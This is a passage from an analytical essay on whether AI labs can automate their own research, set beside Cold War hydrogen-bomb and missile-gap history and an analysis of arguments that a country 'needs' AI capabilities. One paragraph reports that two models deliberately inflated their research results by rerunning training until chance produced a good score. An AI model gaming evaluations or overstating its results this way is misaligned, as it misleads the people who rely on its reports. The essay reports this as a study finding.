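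AI research is also concentrated in a few organisations, so a lab could speed it up without any outside customers. But "a few copies" can still mean thousands. In the earlier invented example of a lab's internal agents, 2,000 employees with ten agents each would be running 20,000 copies. Labs may also use far more computing on each job than customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at "like 10,000x". A lab would need far fewer copies than the hundreds of millions that a whole economy might use, but it could not run them if it were short of chips.

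### Can AI do the research by itself?

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which describes a test of whether a model could carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper that two models had never seen and asked each model to invent something as good. The paper introduced SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 hours on AI chips and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access.

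OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and left out gains from gaming the test, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying methods it already knew. The technique Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with did not improve performance.

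Both models also inflated their results by rerunning almost identical training until chance produced a good score. Transcripts show that this was deliberate, and in one Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A lab that used such a model would need staff to check everything it reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they did not need to invent the method, but having the idea was apparently only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results.

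Kirgis and colleagues found a similar result in an earlier study, summarised in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). They gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The researchers may have been strict because they were judging attempts at their own problems, but scores that low leave little doubt that the papers were poor.

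These tests are good evidence that mid-2026 models could not replace a researcher from start to finish. They are much weaker evidence against the second premise, which requires only that AI make research faster. If a person chooses the idea and the model does the engineering, the person may get several times as much done. The tests also covered only three research problems, and labs have released better models since. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast.

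### The acceleration in pretraining

The other kind of evidence looks at how fast models improve, whoever is doing the work. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

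Pachocki (2026) gave the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and METR analysed them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Since e^0.156 ≈ 1.17, the probability a model typically gives to the right token rises by about 17% a year at the newer pace, compared with about 2% before.

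This is striking because each further cut in loss normally takes more computing power than the last, so we would expect progress to slow. But there are several reasons not to conclude that AI research is going seven times as fast.

One problem is that loss covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and late 2025 while their loss barely changed. The older slope was therefore a poor measure of how fast AI was improving, and the ratio of seven has the same problem.

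The measurements may also be inaccurate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the test text was small, and that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, the early progress would look slower than it was and the later acceleration larger.

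Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and fixed the problem in early 2026. On this account, OpenAI then applied two years of accumulated human research all at once and used computing power that it had not been able to use well before. The loss would fall quickly for a while and then return to roughly its old pace. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim that it is definitely what happened. OpenAI's next few models should help to show whether it is right.

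The pretraining figures support the claim that one important part of AI development sped up at one lab, but they do not show that AI caused it. METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence of that, since it tentatively credited AI with most of the current acceleration there. Lorica adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. But most of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and open-ended research, the kind that went badly in Epoch's test, may be speeding up less.

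### Would the lead keep growing?

The third premise is that the gains compound. Better AI makes researchers faster, but faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so whether the gains compound depends on which effect is stronger. Cotra notes that AI's help has to keep increasing just to keep progress at its new pace.

Suppose a lab's first major improvement takes 12 months, and each later one takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took.

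| Time for each improvement, compared with the last | Time for ten improvements |
|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 4.5 years |
| the same | 10 years |
| 1.1 times | 16 years |

The tenth improvement takes less than two months in the first row and more than two years in the last. A fairly small difference in the multiple therefore determines whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down, and nobody has measured that multiple over more than a year or so of accelerated progress. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this.

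As for the fourth premise, rivals have usually caught up within months, even in hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that determined states can match the best capabilities within months.

That record may be a poor guide to a lab that has automated much of its research. If the leader improves twice as fast, a rival six months behind is twice as far behind in ability. The leader could also stop releasing its best models, which would make it much harder for rivals to train on those models' answers. But it would then give up most of the customers whose money pays for its chips, so it might not be able to do this for long.

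### A position in between

*AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a superintelligent being. In more recent work, they take automated research more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want to study the prospects for AI that improves itself. But they expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit how fast society is transformed more than progress in capabilities does.

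Kapoor and colleagues chart how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously.

On this view, someone can accept that a lab has doubled its pace and still doubt that the lab will soon transform the economy. Even if a model designs a new drug in an afternoon, patients in a trial must still take it for months. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. But Narayanan adds that the broader framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

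The disagreement with people like Cotra is therefore narrower than it first looks. Both sides think AI may speed up AI research a great deal, but they differ over how much the resulting AI could do while everyone else is still adapting. Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger argument about effects that depend on hospitals, courts and employers, but their case is weaker for effects that don't require anyone's agreement, as Kapoor and Narayanan's own remark about attackers implies.

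### Three questions for sorting cases

One can usually tell which kind of race a capability belongs to by asking how many copies the effect needs, who must cooperate, and how quickly rivals can reproduce or counter the capability.

| Use of AI | Copies needed | Who must cooperate | How quickly rivals can copy or counter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising productivity across an economy | millions | managers, workers, customers, regulators | years, since each country has to reorganise its own firms |
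| Attacking through an unknown software flaw | a few | almost nobody | days to months, once someone finds the flaw and users install a repair |
| Protecting a country's software | a few to find the flaws | software makers and everyone who runs their programs | attackers can keep looking for flaws that remain |
| Speeding up AI research | thousands, in one lab | the lab's staff and its suppliers of chips and power | months on past form, perhaps longer if the leader stops releasing models |
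| Proving a famous theorem | one | nobody, apart from people to check it | at once, if the lab publishes the proof |

Adoption surveys are the right evidence for the first row, as long as they measure regular use, and a three-month lag between the best models hardly matters there. The surveys are almost irrelevant to the second row, where the outcome depends on the best model an attacker can get and how fast the attacker's targets install fixes.

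The number of copies needed does not by itself determine how much coming first matters. One run of one model is enough to prove a theorem, but everyone can use the proof the day after it is published, so coming first brings mostly prestige. A secret software flaw is just as easy for others to use once they know about it, but whoever finds it first can do damage before then.

AI research is the hardest case to classify. It needs so few copies and people that one lab could do it without the rest of its country. Whether that would give the country a lasting lead depends on how closely rivals could follow, and the evidence in that last column is the thinnest. Rivals have stayed within months of labs that sold their best models to the public, but nobody has yet seen how closely they would follow a lab that didn't sell its best models.

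## Who had the hydrogen bomb first, and was there a missile gap

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union each had to guess how close behind the other was in nuclear weapons. Much of the record is now public, so we can check some of those guesses. In two famous cases, people drew large conclusions from the claim that one side "had" a weapon when that side had only tested it or built very few.

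### The hydrogen bomb under four definitions

A hydrogen bomb uses the energy released when light atoms fuse, and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb, which splits heavy ones. The yield of a bomb is its energy, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release as much. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons, and a megaton is a million tons. Five tests matter most for deciding who was first:

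| Date | Country | Yield | Could an aircraft have delivered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | No |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | about 400 kilotons | Yes, but the test took place on a tower |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | Yes, but the test took place at ground level |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | Yes, and one did |
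| 21 May 1956 | United States | 3.8 megatons | Yes, and one did |

The American device of 1952 weighed tens of tons and was useless as a weapon. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was small enough for an aircraft, but it was a different, more limited kind of bomb that could not practically have reached the yields of the American tests. In March 1954 the United States tested a bomb in the first of a series of tests that spring. Its designers had expected a yield of six megatons, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes in its reissue of Bethe's *1950* (2025).

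The lead changes hands with each definition:

| What counts as having the hydrogen bomb | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding a device of a megaton or more | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 |
| Testing any bomb that uses fusion and fits in an aircraft | Soviet Union, 1953 | United States, 1954 |
| Testing a megaton bomb that fits in an aircraft | United States, 1954 | Soviet Union, 1955 |
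| Dropping a megaton bomb from an aircraft | Soviet Union, 1955 | United States, 1956 |

Both governments could therefore truthfully claim to be first. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced on 8 August 1953, four days before the Soviet test, that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb.

A physicist would probably care most about the first row, since the 1952 test showed that explosions of this size were possible. Someone planning to protect American cities had more reason to look at the second, because the Soviet bomb of 1953 was about 27 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. With a bomb that powerful, it hardly mattered for a city's defense whether it was a "true" hydrogen bomb.

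The last row makes the Soviet lead look more important than it was. In 1954 the United States put a few hydrogen bombs into its stockpile for emergency use, so it could presumably have dropped one in a war well before November 1955. It first dropped one in a test in 1956, and the bomb missed its target by about four miles. An air drop shows that a crew can deliver a bomb once, but it is weaker evidence that they can hit a target.

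### Whether the United States needed it

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected. Some American scientists and officials responded by calling for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super".

The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, normally decided for itself which new types to develop. But it considered the consequences of the hydrogen bomb too far-reaching to decide alone, according to a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. It consulted, among others, its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

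The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They were not against nuclear weapons in general, since the same report recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and doing more to develop battlefield atomic weapons.

Their main objection was moral. The proposed weapon would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, and using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. Six members wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also thought owning it would turn world opinion against the United States.

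The six members also had strategic arguments. They thought it uncertain that the weapon would work, and far from certain that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from trying, and that if the Soviet Union built the weapon and used it, retaliation with the United States' large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective".

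This last claim is more plausible than it may sound, because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy. By the committee's figures, a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy would devastate 20 to 100 times the area. A country with enough atomic bombs could therefore do similar damage by using 20 to 100 of them in place of each hydrogen bomb. But it would have to get many more bombs past the enemy's defences, so the claim is weaker if few aircraft are likely to get through.

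The committee split over how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six members wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought other countries would probably be able to detect a test by anyone who broke it, and that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

Advocates of the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one. They argued that if the United States gave up the weapon, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst be effectively surrendering. They saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and any other, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*.

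On 31 January 1950 President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, but exactly what he decided is unclear. In a letter to the commission's chairman, Truman (1950) told the commission to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible. His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including this one. In the letter Truman also ordered work on ways of delivering the bomb, as Foster later reminded colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, so Truman was preparing to deploy the bomb before anyone knew how to build it.

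Officials worried that studying the hydrogen bomb would commit them to having it. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes another document's question about whether a programme to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". The General Advisory Committee had already said that the only way to explore the weapon was to develop one and fire it. If that was right, the United States could not find out whether it could have a hydrogen bomb without having one, at least in the sense of having demonstrated it.

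### How the arguments of 1949 turned out

The committee had given an "imaginative and concerted" effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The United States exploded its first device after three years and tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry after a little over four, so the forecast holds up whichever test counts. The Soviet Union took about four years or about six, depending on whether its 1953 bomb counts. The committee had said only that Soviet success within a decade was uncertain, but it would have been a mistake to find that reassuring.

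The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on the American bomb, testified in 1954 that there had been "really no clear technical program" when Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. New calculations then showed that the optimism of late 1949 had very little basis (Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The advocates were right that the weapon was possible, but they did not yet have good technical reasons for thinking so.

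It is harder to say what would have happened if the United States had held back. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes two alternative histories. In both, the Soviet Union still tests its 400-kiloton bomb in August 1953, and the United States can tell at once that fusion supplied some of the energy. In the more likely one, the first Soviet megaton test comes only in 1957 or 1958, well after an American one, because Soviet scientists lack the stimulus and information that American tests actually gave them. In the worst plausible one, that test comes in 1955, as it actually did.

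Even in the worst case, the United States would have had about 27 months' warning. After Truman's decision, the United States took 33 months to explode a device and 49 months to test a bomb that an aircraft could carry. It might have been faster starting in 1953, because it spent some of that time on an approach that did not work and would have kept improving its atomic bombs in the meantime. Still, it could easily have been a year or two behind. Whether that would have been dangerous depends mostly on whether atomic bombs were a sufficient deterrent, as the committee claimed, and we can't determine that from the history of who tested what.

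### Initial operational capability

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a type of missile that could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. In October, it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* describes press reports that credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational launchers when the United States had none.

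American intelligence agencies distinguished between testing a missile and having one ready for war. They used the term "initial operational capability", or IOC, for the date when a military unit first had the missile ready for use. But the definition changed from one document to the next.

| Document | What had to be in place |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 10 prototype missiles, in the hands of trained units at completed launching sites |
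| February 1959 | a completed launching facility, trained crews, supply arrangements and missiles reasonably certain to perform as designed |
| 1960 | about 10 missiles from regular production, in the hands of one or more trained units at existing launching facilities |

The first definition comes from CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which describes the number 10 as arbitrary. The second comes from CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959), which separately mentions a "limited capability" consisting of a few comparatively unproven missiles that the Soviet Union might rush into position for political effect. In the terms used for AI models, this capability would be available but not yet dependable.

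The third definition comes from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which reproduces a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies. The agencies advised planners to assume that the Soviet Union had reached IOC by 1 January 1960, although nobody had identified a Soviet missile unit or any launching site other than the test range. They treated the threshold as crossed because they could not rule out that it had been, much as Anthropic later did with Claude Opus 4.

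The armed services disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had met the definition. The Navy thought there was too little information to say. The Army thought the Soviet Union could launch a few missiles in an emergency, but probably only from its test facilities. The Army still agreed that it was prudent to plan as if IOC had occurred.

The agencies' date turned out to be remarkably accurate. The first launch pad outside the test range, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, reportedly went on combat duty on 31 December 1959. But the agencies were badly wrong about what came next. They had defined IOC as the start of a planned build-up, and hardly any followed for the missile that had reached it.

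### From hundreds of launchers to a handful

In December 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have its first 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first 10. On the fastest schedule, it would have had 500 by mid-1960. During 1958 the agencies pushed the date for the first 10 back to 1959, because the Soviet Union was testing fewer missiles than they had expected. They also decided that reaching 500 would probably take three years, after looking more closely at the work of building launch sites and training crews.

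Starting with the estimate approved in February 1960, the agencies counted launchers as well as missiles. A missile cannot be used in an attack without a launcher, fuelling equipment and a crew, and launchers are also a much better sign of how much work a country has done. The following figures are for launchers in mid-1961, except for the main September figure, which is for September itself.

| Estimate issued | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
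|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 50 missiles in all | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | not separate | about 50 |
| Later count | 4 | | |

The later count comes from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. It gives four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. RussianSpaceWeb lists six pads for this first type of missile, four at Plesetsk and two at the test range. The two sources are compatible because the last two pads at Plesetsk went on duty only in July 1961.

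The September revision, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was still too high but far closer than the forecasts of 1960. It also predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the later count for that date is 91. In August 1960, even the Army and Navy had expected 200 by then, and the Air Force 700.

### The error about production

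The forecasts of hundreds of missiles rested on very little evidence. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. Air Force analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. When the bombers did not appear, the analysts applied the same number to missiles.

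They later supported it with calculations. They used photographs to estimate the floor space of Soviet factories and how many missiles each could make if it used that space efficiently. They assumed that output would rise as workers gained experience, and that the Soviet Union would build more factories. This may have been a reasonable estimate of what the Soviet Union could produce, but it was weak evidence of what the country was producing.

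Soviet leaders had decided, probably in about 1958, to deploy only a few of their first type of missile and to concentrate on a smaller successor. The first type was a dependable rocket, and Soviet engineers went on using it to launch spacecraft. But it was impractical to deploy in large numbers as a weapon, because it needed huge support facilities and crews could not leave it fuelled for long.

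Soviet statements made the error worse. Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing.

The services also had an interest in the answer. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would control. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained from a low estimate. That was a reason to check their figures, but Kaplan reports that others discounted them partly because of it, even though they were the closest to the truth.

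### The confusion between a test and a force

A second error was to treat a tested missile as evidence of a fielded force. People often argued publicly that because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, it could destroy American air bases. The intelligence agencies were more careful, but they still took the Soviet Union's continued testing of its first missile as their strongest evidence that it would deploy that missile widely.

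Even the number of Soviet tests was disputed. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the head of the CIA that the Soviet Union must have tested far more than the six ICBMs the agency had counted. His company had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so six were too few if the Soviet Union was going to deploy the forecast 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. The argument was logical, but it wrongly treated the forecast as evidence against the count. Over the following months, CIA analysts slowly concluded that the count was right and the forecast was wrong.

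They were slow because it is hard to show that something does not exist. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have deployed ICBMs. It confirmed only the test range and classed four others as possible. The Air Force replied that the agencies had missed the missiles. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so nobody could prove otherwise.

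Satellites began to change this in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. If the Soviet Union had had 150 launchers, in groups of eight spread at random over the likely area, there would have been about 19 complexes, and the chance of finding five or fewer in half the area would have been only about 3%. The actual evidence against 150 launchers was stronger, because some of the five complexes were not yet operational. The calculation assumes that the sites were not disguised, but some American generals believed the Soviet Union had hidden them in places such as barns and monasteries.

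Who was ahead in missiles also depends on the definition. The Soviet Union was the first to test an ICBM, in August 1957. The United States deployed its first unit in 1959, shortly before the Soviet Union, and then expanded its force much faster. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

But Western Europeans had reason to take the Soviet missile force seriously. The September 1961 estimate was that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet Union probably did have hundreds of missiles ready to fire, if the count includes those that could not reach the United States.

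### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A rival's AI capability may not take years to matter once someone has demonstrated it. The Soviet Union needed another missile, launcher and crew for each additional threat, whereas a lab can copy a trained model in minutes and run the copies on any suitable chips it already has. With enough chips, it might go from one working model to thousands of copies in a day.

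AI systems also improve faster than missiles did. The Soviet Union started urgent work on its second missile in about 1958 and did not have many ready until 1962. A lab can improve a model's harness within days and release a better model within months. A model that is too unreliable or expensive to deploy in January may be reliable and cheap enough by June, so an accurate estimate can go out of date before anyone acts on it.

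Copying also makes a lead easier to lose. A country whose spies photographed a missile still had to be able to build one, but someone who steals a model's parameters has the model itself. A lab that publishes an open-weight model gives every rival the same capability at once.

The closest counterpart to the missile launcher is probably the supply of chips, which limits how many copies of a model a lab can run. A satellite photograph of a launch pad shows roughly what the pad is for. A photograph of a large data centre is less informative, because one that is training a new model looks much the same from above as one that is running thousands of agents or streaming films.

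## Arguing that a country or lab needs a capability it lacks

In 1949, and again after Sputnik, Americans argued that the United States needed new capabilities because of what the Soviet Union had, or might soon have. Politicians now argue the same way about AI. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Neither remark specifies a capability or what the United States would use it for.

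### What "needs" leaves out

If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for. If she wants to avoid sunburn, sunscreen might do just as well. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, which describes a dispute over whether every claim about need is incomplete without a stated purpose. Brian Barry thought so, and concluded that the only interesting questions are about the purposes.

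David Wiggins, whose papers on need include *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (2006), distinguished two senses of the word "need". In the instrumental sense, the purpose can be almost anything, so the speaker has to supply it. In the categorical sense, the purpose is part of the word's meaning and is to keep a human being from harm, so it would be bizarre to ask why a baby needs a clean nappy.

An instrumental need is only as important as the purpose it serves. An arsonist may need a match to start a fire, but his need doesn't give anyone a reason to hand him one.

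Fletcher argues in *Needing and Necessity* that "needs" has the same meaning in both kinds of case, and that claims about need are always claims about what some goal or standard requires. "Hillary Clinton needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" means that she has that many in every relevant possibility in which she wins. Similarly, we can say that a country needs X for purpose Y if it has X in every realistic possibility in which it achieves Y.

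National survival may be a categorical need, or close to one, but a model is only a means to it. Everyone needs food, but someone with plenty of rice does not need bread. An argument that a country needs a capability must therefore show that the country has no adequate substitute, not just that the capability would be useful.

### The usual argument

People who say that their country or company needs an AI capability usually have something like this in mind:

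1. A rival has the capability or soon will.
2. Having it gives the rival a serious advantage over us.
3. Nothing we hold is an adequate substitute.
4. We can obtain it in usable form, in time and at an acceptable cost.
5. So we need it.

Strictly speaking, the fourth premise is about whether to pursue the capability, not whether it is needed, since a patient can need a drug that nobody has invented. The premise still matters because a crash programme that cannot succeed is pointless.

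The first premise often mixes a report with a forecast. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, predicts that China will "field Mythos-level capability within months". That could mean that a Chinese lab will match Claude Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark, or that Chinese military hackers will use such a model every day. Daily military use could come long after the benchmark result, as the Soviet missile build-up came long after the first missile tests.

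Anyone defending the second premise has to explain what the rival could do to us. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI progress without giving up America's lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei warns that if Chinese projects took the lead, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that a better model does not produce drones by itself, because somebody also has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Bauschard would ask whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the rival can deploy it at scale, whether it would defeat our countermeasures, and whether it would outlast the next model release.

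People often skip the third premise, perhaps because matching a rival's weapon seems like the obvious response. But a substitute can be quite different. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee thought a large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. A company worried about a rival's hacking model might be able to protect itself with an older model, quicker software updates, or backups kept offline.

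The fourth premise covers everything that makes a capability deployable. Timing matters too, because a capability meant to prevent an attack is no use for that purpose if it arrives afterward. The downsides of pursuing a capability include how rivals respond, which a budget usually leaves out.

### When "has" changes its meaning

Suppose a rival shows in one exercise that an AI model can coordinate 50 drones well enough to get past air defences. A general then argues that the rival has AI-driven drone swarms, that a country with such swarms could destroy our air force, and that we therefore need them.

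| What "has drone swarms" means | Does the rival have them? | Would that let it destroy our air force? |
|---|---|---|
| It has flown one in an exercise | Yes | No |
| It has thousands of drones and trained units ready | No | Perhaps |

Each premise is plausible in one row, but the two are never plausible in the same row. The general's argument seems convincing only because "has" changes meaning between the premises, which philosophers call equivocation. A writer can avoid this by replacing "has" with "demonstrated" or "deployable" and using the same word throughout.

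People often take a rival's new capability as proof that their own country is falling behind. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, point out that people said this about the United States after Sputnik, and again in January 2025 when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a new model. Within days, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment". It was good evidence that a Chinese lab could build a strong model, but much weaker evidence about how many copies China could run or how Chinese firms and soldiers would use them.

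The general could repair the argument by adding that the rival can go from one exercise to a full force before anyone can respond. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, similarly claims that a regime whose model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drones could field it in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for hacking and for new software on existing drones, but not for drones that nobody has built. So the argument may work for a country with 10,000 suitable drones in its warehouses but fail for one with 50.

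The opposite mistake is to dismiss a rival because few people use its technology. In April 2026 an adoption survey would have found almost no use of Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Yet one of them, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed almost 20 times as many security flaws that month as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic. A hostile user might have exploited those flaws instead. The small number of users rightly did not reassure a Chinese security analyst, who compared the model to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people who were still sharpening their swords.

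The word "has" changes meaning here too. Someone who dismisses the rival by saying it doesn't have the capability means that the rival hasn't adopted it widely, but a few dependable copies would be enough to do the damage.

### Must the United States be first, or should it put adoption first?

The idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance helped motivate the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic makes a more careful case for an American lead. It doubts that the competition has a finish line, and divides it into four fronts: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition.

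Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front. Better models attract more users, and they can speed up research on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials. A country with more chips can also run more experiments and so discover better algorithms. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as models increasingly help to build their successors. It thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese labs from distilling American models.

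Anthropic describes the purpose as partly military and partly political. Authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, and powerful AI might end that dependence. Anthropic sells frontier models and would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. This interest is a reason to want independent evidence that leads grow, though it does not refute the argument.

Some analysts would put adoption first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the AI race as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and argues that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that benchmark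 leads change hands every month and give no lasting advantage. That is truer of labs than of countries. American models led the main overall comparisons in May, October and December 2026, although the leading lab changed.

Rhodium Group makes the better objection that being first would not be enough. China controls much of the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and could use that control to hold up American production of robots and self-driving cars, however good American models were. Anthropic partly agrees, accepting that if China brought models slightly behind the frontier into its economy and security services faster, and sold cheap AI around the world, the benefits could outweigh the disadvantage of having less intelligent models.

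People who want to be first take "having" AGI to mean that one lab can run enough dependable agents to do its research, even if no one outside uses them. People who prioritize adoption take it to mean that ordinary firms use AI well enough to produce more. The choice between these goals depends mostly on whether a lab's internal lead keeps growing. According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some people expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that lasting dominance requires a breakthrough that the leader can defend, and expresses doubt that there will be one.

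One could test this by tracking how far Chinese models lag behind American ones at release as American labs automate more of their research. If the lag grew from three months to a year, and new chip controls did not explain the change, the case for being first would be much stronger. If it stayed at a few months, the United States would probably gain more by helping hospitals and factories use the models it already has. The test would not detect a lead held by a lab that kept its best models to itself.

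### Does China need frontier models?

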